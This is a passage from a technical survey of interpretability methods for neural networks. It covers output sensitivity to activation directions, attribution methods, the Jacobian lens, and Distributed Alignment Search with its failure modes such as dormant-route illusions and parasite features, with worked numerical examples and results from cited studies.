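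Cui and colleagues keep the fewest directions whose eigenvalues make up a chosen share of the total. In VGG-19, an image classifier, they needed only dozens of directions to reach a 95% share in layers with up to tens of thousands of neurons. Another summary is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The ratio can be small even when much of the sensitivity lies outside the top few directions. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.001 give a ratio of about 4, although the thousand small ones make up half of the total.

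### Sensitivity of the whole output distribution

Instead of choosing one answer, a researcher can ask how much a step changes the model's entire prediction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before the step, p, and after it, p′:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ).

Let z be the logits and J the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. A small step v changes the logits by approximately Δz = Jv. Since the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, substituting the new logits gives

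KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ) − Σ pᵢ Δzᵢ.

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of Δz plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, so only half the variance remains. In matrix form, this variance is ΔzᵀFΔz with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Replacing Δz by Jv gives

KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ.

The divergence has no first-order term in v because it is at its minimum, zero, when v = 0. Curvature in the later layers adds only terms of third order and above.

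Suppose two words each have probability 0.5 and a step raises the logit of one by 0.2. The variance of the change is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, so the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, close to the exact value of 0.00499. If one word already has probability 0.99, the same change in logits gives a divergence of about 0.0002, which is 25 times smaller. A model can therefore look insensitive to a direction just because it is already confident in its prediction.

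G is closely related to the matrix C. It is exactly the average outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself, taken over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction, so computing it doesn't require the correct answer. The leading eigenvectors of G are the directions that change the prediction most, whatever the change is about, so some of them may be unrelated to the property that a probe decodes.

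For a model with a large vocabulary, J can have hundreds of millions of entries, so Shafran and Geva avoid writing it out. They use automatic differentiation to compute Jv for a chosen v, multiply the result by F, and run a backward pass to get Gv. Repeating this process is enough to find the leading eigenvectors of G.

They also tested the KL formula on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They moved activations along 64 random directions by lengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. In an earlier study, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved activations by up to 101 units, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two ordinary activations. Along many directions, the divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line.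 A local formula based on G at the starting point describes the flat part but does not predict where it ends.

The gradient is also not always the best direction for an intervention. Let q be the gradient of a concept score, such as one that compares "runs" with "run". A step along q raises the score fastest per unit of length. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) instead looks for the step that raises the score by a given amount while changing the prediction as little as possible, and shows that this step points along G⁺q, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. If q = (1, 1) and G is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, q lies at 45° to the first axis, but G⁺q = (1, 0.01) lies almost along it.

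In experiments on three verb inflections, Wang and colleagues compared this step with a version that replaces G with the identity matrix. When both were adjusted to change the verb form by the same amount, the change to unrelated words was smaller with G, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. A comparison with a probe should therefore specify whether it uses q or G⁺q. The gradient q is a set of weights on coordinates, like a probe's weight vector, while G⁺q is a displacement, like a steering vector or an activation pattern.

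### Testing a given direction with TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive the output is to a given direction, whereas the methods above search for sensitive directions. In the usual example, one trains a linear classifier to separate activations for striped images from those for random images, and takes its normalised weight vector v as the concept activation vector. For each zebra image, one then computes ∇m·v, where m is the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this product is positive.

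The score counts only the sign of each product, so a tiny positive product counts as much as a large one. If the later layers are linear, the gradient is the same on every input, so any direction, even a random one, scores 0 or 1 unless it is exactly orthogonal to the gradient. A TCAV score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of vectors from classifiers trained to separate two random sets of images.

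The score is also only as reliable as the concept vector, which varies with the random images used to train it and may point in a misleading direction even with unlimited data. In the previous section's network with m = 2x₁ − x₂, the best probe is orthogonal to the gradient. With a finite sample, the probe would deviate slightly to one side or the other, so the TCAV score would be 0 or 1 by chance. The mean difference, however, has a clearly positive dot product with the gradient.

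### Sensitivity and contribution

A direction with a large gradient contributes little to the output if activations hardly vary along it. Suppose the gradient with respect to one coordinate is 10 and, on a given input, that coordinate deviates from its average by 0.01. To first order, this changes the output by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Another coordinate has a gradient of 0.5 but deviates by 4, which changes the output by 2. Despite its smaller gradient, the second coordinate contributes 20 times as much. The third coordinate in the first section's invented network is the extreme case, since it has the largest gradient but contributes nothing.

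Attribution methods estimate contributions relative to a baseline, such as an average activation or the activation on another input. The simplest multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. Attribution patching uses this product to approximate interchange interventions. If h is the original activation and h′ comes from the second sentence, the estimated effect of transplanting the component along u is

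(∇m·u)(u·h′ − u·h).

Measuring the effects of interchanges directly requires rerunning the later layers for every direction, layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each sentence and a single backward pass, so it is useful for choosing the few interventions worth running.

The estimate fails when the output saturates. For example, if m = min(x, 1), x = 4 and the baseline is 0, the true difference in output is 1. Multiplying the change in input, 4, by the gradient at x = 4, which is 0, gives an estimate of 0. Using the gradient at the baseline, which is 1, gives 4.

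Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the activation before multiplying by the difference. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying this by the difference gives the correct contribution of 1. In general, the contributions of all coordinates add up to the difference in output, provided one samples enough points along the path.

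Attributions can sum to the correct total and still differ from the effects of ablation. For example, let m = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both coordinates at 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each coordinate, but setting either one to zero leaves m at 1 because the other is sufficient. The average gradient also depends on how the network behaves along the path between the two activations, which includes points that ordinary text may never produce.

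### How sensitive language models are to probe directions

Shafran and Geva used G to compare directions found by different methods. They tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, at five depths in the four models. For each concept, they generated texts that express it and neutral texts, then collected the tokens that occurred only in the texts expressing the concept. They measured the concept by q, the total probability that the model gives to these tokens.

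To first order, a step v changes q by the covariance, across the vocabulary and weighted by p, between membership of the token set and the change in logits, Jv. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, which gives three factors:

- Capacity is the standard deviation of Jv, equal to √(vᵀGv). It measures how much v changes the prediction at all.
- Responsiveness is the standard deviation of membership, √(q(1 − q)). It is largest when q is 0.5 and about 16 times smaller when q is 0.001.
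- Alignment is the correlation between membership and Jv. If it is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

Shafran and Geva then added mean-difference directions to activations on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. The concept's probability rose 84% less when capacity was low, and 95% less when responsiveness was low, than when all three were high. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. Steering can therefore fail because the context leaves no room for the concept, even if the model is sensitive to the direction.

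The sensitivity was concentrated in a few dimensions. The median participation ratio of G was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. These ratios are for single contexts, and the sensitive directions change between contexts. When Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting the same concept in different contexts, the directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from another context kept less than a tenth of the best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

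Mean-difference directions had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length, and the weight vectors of logistic probes had 38% more. Both increases are modest compared with that of the most sensitive direction in a given context. With a participation ratio of about 1% of the dimensions, that direction must have at least nine times the capacity of a typical random one.

The random baseline may also exaggerate the advantage of probes and mean differences. Shafran and Geva drew random directions uniformly, without regard to how activations vary. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions affected GPT-2's output less than the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using directions along which activations vary, regardless of the concept.

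If probes put weight on insensitive directions, removing that weight should make them better for steering. Shafran and Geva averaged G over their training texts and trained new probes restricted to the subspace spanned by the average's top 128 eigenvectors. They steered text generation with both the restricted and unrestricted probes, and had a language model rate how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was.

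| Model | Median improvement in steering score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 118% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% |

Restricting the probes to the sensitive subspace lowered their median accuracy at detecting the concept only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the subspace contained most of the information needed for detection. Steering with the restricted probes often worked about as well as steering with the mean difference, which doesn't require gradients.

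It is less certain that sensitivity explains the improvement. Confining a probe to 128 directions also regularises it, and the previous section showed that an ordinary ridge penalty can turn a probe towards a direction that works under intervention. The comparison included ordinary probes, mean differences and a supervised steering method, but it lacked a probe confined to the 128 directions of greatest variance, a control that would separate the two explanations.

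### Gradient subspaces over the course of training

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) asked whether, as a model learns, the gradient subspace retains as much decodable information as a subspace built from class averages. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Each prompt paired several entities with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a query for one entity's task. They tested whether probes could decode the correct task from a middle layer at the last token.

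They projected the activations onto two subspaces of the same rank and trained a probe on each projection. One subspace came from the average activations for the different tasks, and the other from the principal directions of the gradients of the correct answer's margin over other answers. The table gives rank correlations with the training step, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Pythia size | Checkpoints | Accuracy on the full activation | Accuracy in gradient subspace minus accuracy in class-mean subspace |
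|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | −0.86* |
| 410M | 10 | +0.47 | −0.81* |
| 1B | 14 | +0.89* | −0.90* |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00* | −0.89* |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96* | +0.36 |

In the 1B and 1.4B models, the task became easier to decode during training, but the gradient subspace fell behind the class-mean subspace. The same trend in the two smallest models means little because their probes stayed close to chance accuracy. The 6.9B model did not replicate the trend. Its results moved in the opposite direction, but with seven checkpoints and p = 0.44, they are compatible with no trend.

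Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the alignment of the two subspaces directly in the 1.4B model and detected no trend (a correlation of 0.43, p = 0.35), so the falling difference doesn't mean that the subspaces moved apart. The comparison of accuracies also favours the class means, because they come from the same labels the probe has to predict.

When the model answers wrongly, the gradient of the correct answer's margin shows which changes would help the correct answer, but these may not involve the directions that produced the error. The label matters less for a contrast between two fixed words, such as "goes" and "go", because swapping which word is correct only reverses the gradient's sign and leaves ggᵀ unchanged. With many possible answers, the label determines which contrasts enter the average. G avoids this dependence on the label by weighting answers by the model's probabilities.

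Larger steps gave a different result in the 1.4B model. When the model answered wrongly, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector built from probe weights that pointed from the chosen answer to the correct one and was half as long as the activation. This repaired 9 of 324 errors at training step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length repaired 5, 12 and 21. The model evidently became much more responsive to probe directions early in training, although the edited layer differed between checkpoints, which may account for part of the change. A model can therefore respond strongly to a probe's directions even as the probe can decode less from the gradient subspace.

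### Averaging the Jacobian over contexts

If sensitive directions change with the context, researchers can look for those that have a consistent effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, does this with the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, the researchers take the activation at one position and compute the derivatives of the final layer's activations, at the same and all later positions, with respect to it. They average the resulting matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiply the average by the matrix that converts final activations into logits.

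Each row of the result is a direction for one token. Apart from a normalisation step, it is the average gradient of that token's present and future logits. Averaging is meant to separate an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word from how the model uses that activation in one particular prompt. The readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, which fits Shafran and Geva's finding that sensitive directions vary most between contexts in early layers.

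Averaging derivatives again allows opposed gradients to cancel. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the average Jacobian's response to a direction is the product of three quantities: the average size of the direction's effect, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. A direction with a large effect in every context can therefore still get a response of zero if those effects cancel.

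In one constructed set of sequences, a preceding symbol determines whether an observation means what it appears to mean or the opposite. When both readings are equally common, the average Jacobian of an ideal predictor gives the observation no weight, even though the observation is always informative. In small transformers trained on these sequences, the observation's effect was much more consistent across contexts than in the ideal predictor, so averaging lost less than the theory predicts.

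Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction selected by the average Jacobian can account for arbitrarily much or little of the variance in activations. Like a single gradient, the average Jacobian measures sensitivity, so estimating a direction's contribution still requires the activations.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses the same matrix, the averaged Jacobian, to divide the whole activation space. Its singular vectors are ordered by how strongly a change along them carries through to the final layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the paper calls the first 1,536 of 2,304 directions "live" and the rest "quiet". This cut-off keeps two thirds of the dimensions, whereas the participation ratios above were around 1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the cut-off was chosen for average effects on the final activation, while the participation ratio summarises how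 concentrated the effects on the next-word probabilities are in a single context.

Projecting activations onto the live subspace improved probing on one benchmark and gave more variable results on another. Noroozi and colleagues caution that quiet directions may still matter in some contexts. Some may be quiet only because their effects have opposite signs in different contexts and cancel in the average.

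## Finding directions by intervening on the model

Researchers can also find a direction by editing activations, running the model, and adjusting the direction until the model gives the intended output. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which supplied the reference directions for the ridge probes above, does this with interchange interventions.

### How DAS learns a subspace

DAS starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method and write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables. For agreement, it might be "find the number of the subject, then choose the matching verb form". The aim is to find a subspace that behaves like the variable "number of the subject":

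1. Choose a base input and a source input. Work out from the algorithm what the output should be if the base had the source's value of the variable. For the base "The boy that holds the keys" and the source "The dogs that chase the cat", "goes" should become "go".
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations h (base) and h′ (source) at the chosen layer and position.
3. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them into new coordinates.
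4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
5. Let the model continue from the edited activation. The loss is minus the log-probability of the expected output.
6. Change R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, with the model's own weights fixed, and repeat for many pairs.
7. On pairs held out of the search, count how often the model gives the expected output. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

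If the rows of U are the first k rows of R, steps 3 and 4 turn h into h + UᵀU(h′ − h). Rotating the k coordinates among themselves leaves UᵀU unchanged, so DAS determines a subspace but not a particular basis for it.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden activation is the input rotated by 20°, and its answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base (0, 1) gives h = (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives h′ = (0.60, 1.28). Taking x₁ from the source should change the answer to "true". Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Replacing the component along (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true".

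In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They compared three algorithms that all solve this task but use different intermediate variables. The table gives interchange accuracy for networks with 16 neurons per layer and eight-dimensional interventions. Guessing gives 50%.

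| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These are accuracies on the training pairs, for the best of three random starts of the search. Even so, the search failed for the first object's identity, so it doesn't succeed for every variable.

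### Searching for damage

Another kind of search looks for the subspace whose ablation does the most damage. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) study how models calculate the time between two dates. They call their method DAS, but train it with ablation instead of interchange. They describe minimising the task loss under ablation, which would find the subspace whose removal does the least damage. However, their theory defines the target as the direction whose removal changes the output most, and removing the subspace they report destroys the model's accuracy.

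A damage search and an interchange search can return different directions. Suppose the output is m = h₁h₂, where h₁ is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and h₂ is 3 on every input. Setting either coordinate to zero makes m zero, so a damage search could return h₂, which carries no information about number. An interchange search would not return h₂, because swapping in the source's value of 3 changes nothing, whereas an interchange along h₁ switches the verb between singular and plural when the base and source subjects differ in number.

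A damage search therefore finds whatever the later layers depend on, regardless of what it represents. Ablating to the average instead of zero would remove this particular problem, since h₂ would stay at 3. But unlike an interchange, it wouldn't show which value of a variable produces which output. Even if a probe's direction for grammatical number is orthogonal to a subspace that a damage search found, the model may still use that direction for number.

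### Choosing the rank, layer, pairs and controls

A rank that is too small may miss part of the variable. In the object-matching network, accuracy for the two matching relations was 88% with one dimension, 97% with two and 100% with eight. A rank that is too large makes the test easier to pass, because at k = d an interchange replaces the whole activation. Fadnavis and colleagues chose rank 4 because the damage stopped growing at that rank. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation.

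A successful intervention is also stronger evidence for some choices of pairs than for others. If the expected output is always the source sentence's own answer, copying the whole activation at a late layer will pass the test. Pairs are better when the expected output differs from both sentences' own answers, such as "go" when the source sentence would continue with "bark". The training set should also include pairs where the variable has the same value in both sentences, so the output should stay the same.

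As the table shows, a variable that DAS finds in one layer may be absent from the next. Near the end of the model, a subspace may contain little more than the answer. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic from text and images, intervened at layer 37, where edits still had a causal effect and three layers remained to process the edited activation. Searches from three random starts found rank-32 subspaces with similar effects. The study describes the subspace as giving "moderate causal control" and does not treat it as the unique or complete representation of the answer.

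The effect of an intervention also needs to be compared with a baseline. Fadnavis and colleagues compared each subspace with at least 25 random ones of the same rank. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks. Its accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS can search among more accidental effects in a wide random network. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) measures the effects of random subspaces and a simple splice of activations, and counts only the margin above these baselines.

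### A direction that works through a dormant route

A subspace can pass on held-out pairs even if the model does not ordinarily use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. An interchange along v has an effect only if the base and the source differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. The direction v can get the first property from one component and the second from another, unrelated component.

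Suppose a component of the network has two coordinates. The first is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but the later layers add four times its value to m, the preference for the singular verb. For a singular base, the rest of the network contributes 1.5, so m = 1.5. The base activation is (1, 0) and the plural source activation is (−1, 0). Interchanges have these results:

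| What is swapped | Edited activation | m |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −2.5 |

Only a swap along the diagonal direction makes the model give the plural verb a higher probability than the singular. The swap uses a difference in the first coordinate to set the second to a value that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two parts maximises this effect, so a search that optimises for the effect will tend to find that mixture.

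Ablating the diagonal also fails to expose the problem. It changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers m to −0.5, as if the network had lost information it needed. But ablating both coordinates leaves m at 1.5.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The right completion is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had shown that the model represents which name came first, and Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction carrying this information at two places in layer 8. One was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The other was inside the MLP, which expands the activation into a vector four times as long and then maps it back to its original length with an output matrix.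 At least three quarters of the longer vector's dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, and these form the matrix's null space.

The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name and the share of sentences where the preference reversed. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What is swapped | Reduction in preference | Reversals |
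|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the null space of the attention heads known to read the name order. Without its null-space part, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation does not reduce the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference more than the direction in the trained MLP did, although a random MLP cannot have learned anything about names.

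They recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier signal must pass through it. Inside an MLP, activations can vary with a piece of information without affecting the output, while the signal the model uses bypasses the MLP.

### Whether using the null space is a fault

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that a direction the model really uses need not be orthogonal to the null space of the next layer, because earlier layers produce activations that vary in many ways and the next layer need not read all of this variation.

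Wu and colleagues give the example of a network with the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The third coordinate carries x to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping activations along (0, 0.4, 0.2) transmits only 20% of a change in x to the output, so Makelov and colleagues' test would reject a faithful direction.

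That figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45. An interchange along a direction uses a unit vector, and rescaling this vector to unit length makes the same swap transmit all of the change. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the parts, so a short vector cannot explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%. The general point holds without the example. Activations in this network vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes a coordinate that the output does not depend on, just as an activation pattern can include coordinates that the later layers do not use.

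Wu and colleagues also object that if intervening on an MLP direction reverses only 4.2% of answers, the search for a direction there has failed. In their replication, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so changing one can affect the answer without reversing it.

The dispute also covers a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change which fact GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city of a landmark. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction will overfit, and that the experiment tests only the hypothesis "return the source's answer". This is a good reason to discount the experiment as evidence about DAS trained on proper data. The objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names,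 objects and sentence templates for testing.

The result of swapping the whole MLP activation is better evidence about what the model ordinarily uses than the null-space test is. If real differences between sentences reached the output through this MLP, the swap should have moved the preference in the right direction.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can combine unrelated directions even when neither is disconnected or dormant. It defines three terms:

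- A discriminative direction separates inputs with a property from inputs without it, by some margin.
- A steering direction controls a kind of output: a large enough positive component produces one output, and a large enough negative component produces the other.
- A parasite feature links a discriminative direction to a causally independent steering direction, so that the model passes an interchange test for a variable it does not compute.

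The paper illustrates this with gender and verb number. An English model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The paper considers a copy of the model with one extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every text. But an intervention can use a direction halfway between this neuron and one that controls verb number. Replacing the "man" sentence's component along that direction with the "woman" sentence's can make the copy continue the "man" sentence with "are".

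An extra neuron is unnecessary in real models, because many directions already separate subjects by gender. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case. More generally, the model may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing "he" or "she", the steering direction may be active on ordinary text, and the two directions need not be orthogonal. Sutter and colleagues admit that "causally independent" is hard to define for a neural network, but they offer sufficient conditions, such as the two properties being unrelated in the training data.

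The risk grows with the flexibility of the map from activations to new coordinates. If an invertible matrix Φ replaces the rotation, swapping the first coordinate gives

h + (r·(h′ − h)) w,

where r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of Φ⁻¹. The edit reads a difference along r and writes it along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general matrix requires only r·w = 1, so it can read one direction and write another with any amplification. In the two-coordinate example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10) would move the second coordinate by −20 instead of −1.

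Sutter and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists whenever inputs cluster tightly enough along the discriminative direction. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify, so the inputs must be far apart along the discriminative direction compared with how much they vary along the steering direction.

Their experiments used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. They first trained this combined map on 400 pairs, with 50 more for testing, to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs and masculine subjects singular ones. They scored each intervention by how far it shifted the log-odds towards the expected verb form. The effect was strong in Pythia 1B, where layer 4 was the best layer. The best layer of Qwen2 1.5B scored 2.8 with the combined map and 2.0 with a rotation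 alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores with the two methods were both about 2.5, which multiplies the odds of the expected form by roughly twelve. Ordinary DAS, which uses only a rotation, can evidently find parasite features as well.

The second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had proposed that the model computes whether to carry a one, as in 27 + 64 = 91 but not 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing the first sum's carry value with "no carry" from the second should then change the model's answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the extended map found it, with the strongest effect at layer 20.

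Three further tests suggest that it had not found a variable the model uses:

- The same method could make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible addition algorithm does this.
- Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the learned plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other.
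- Ablating the plane reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.

For comparison, they trained the same map on actual subject-verb number agreement in Pythia 1B, where it scored 4.3. There, singular subjects already lay in the part of the plane that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the part that produces plural ones. The map therefore does not always produce the diagonal pattern.

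The gender example is parasitic by construction, but the case against the carry variable is less complete. Success with 10 isn't evidence of a carry variable, because every other number succeeds too. Llama could still have one, possibly a non-linear one. The ablation result is also limited evidence, because models can sometimes compensate when researchers remove a part.

### Maps without restrictions

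Interchange accuracy is uninformative if there is no limit on the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an arbitrary invertible map can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs give different activations and that each output can be produced by some activation. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, matching the inputs to an activation that produces the expected output.

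Their experiments support this. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the object-matching task, non-linear maps exceeded 80% in networks with random weights. Simpler maps became sufficient for language models as training progressed, so a map's complexity still gives some information about what a model has learned.

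*One mechanism for many mental spaces* responds to this result by allowing only linear, orthonormal subspaces and by subtracting its baselines. The restriction rules out the lookup table, but the GPT-2 Medium case shows that parasite features are still possible.

### A subspace that represents something else

Researchers can also mislabel a subspace that has a real role in the model. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones, but the subspace seemed to represent the model's own prediction rather than arithmetic truth. On held-out examples, a probe for the prediction was perfect, while a probe for the truth performed at chance. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they corrected their errors without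 using the subspace.

Researchers commonly train DAS only on examples that the model gets right. The truth and the model's prediction are the same on those examples, so this training can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires examples that the model gets wrong.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT. A 256-dimensional subspace seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100% interchange accuracy. A second search, inside that subspace, found a part that represented the identity of a single word, with 98% accuracy. The subspace actually represented the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the answer. In the object-matching network, the same test gave only 51%, so that subspace did represent the relation itself.

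### Checks for a learned direction

These failures are a reason to repeat the search in settings where it should fail. Running it on an untrained network shows how much the method can extract from random structure. A more informative test is to run it on a trained network with the wrong target, such as making the carry change the sum by 7. If the search reaches similar accuracy with the wrong target, success with the right one is not evidence that the model computes the variable.

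Testing on new inputs reveals overfitting, but changing only the words may not reveal a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make Llama's judgement of a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On reviews with entirely new nouns and adjectives, an intervention still made the intended judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other. Test inputs therefore need to include cases where the proposed variable differs from its rivals, just as the models' errors provided cases where truth differed from prediction.

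Keeping edited activations close to natural ones also helps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a penalty for unnatural activations to the search. In Boundless DAS, this brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The penalty should make dormant directions harder to exploit. It protects less against parasite features, because the edited activation may resemble one that the model ordinarily produces for a different input.

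The most direct check is to intervene separately on the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs and the part that moves the output. If the model uses the learned direction, ordinary inputs should differ in the part that moves the output, and swapping that part alone should change the output. In the two-coordinate example, the output stays the same whether we swap either part or both. A failed swap is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction when the model has another copy of the information, as in Hao and Linzen's sentences with a second cue to the subject's number.

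## Measuring the overlap between two subspaces

One angle describes how two directions lie relative to each other. Two planes need two angles, because they can share one direction and be orthogonal in the other. Two subspaces of rank k need k angles, called the principal angles.

### Computing the angles

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the pair already chosen, and so on. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, set out the standard way to compute them without a search:

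1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, meaning k vectors of length one that are orthogonal to one another. Put them in the columns of two d × k matrices, U and V.
2. Compute UᵀV, the k × k matrix of dot products between the two bases.
3. Take its singular values, which are the cosines of the principal angles.

This works because every unit vector in the first subspace is Ua for some unit vector a, and every unit vector in the second is Vb for some unit vector b. Their dot product is aᵀ(UᵀV)b, and its maximum is the largest singular value of UᵀV.

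For example, we can compare the plane of the first two coordinates in three-dimensional space with the plane spanned by the probe weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 4). The weight vectors are not orthogonal, so we subtract from the second its component along the first, which leaves (0, 3, 4), and divide by the length to get (0, 0.6, 0.8). The matrix UᵀV then has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0° and 53.1°.

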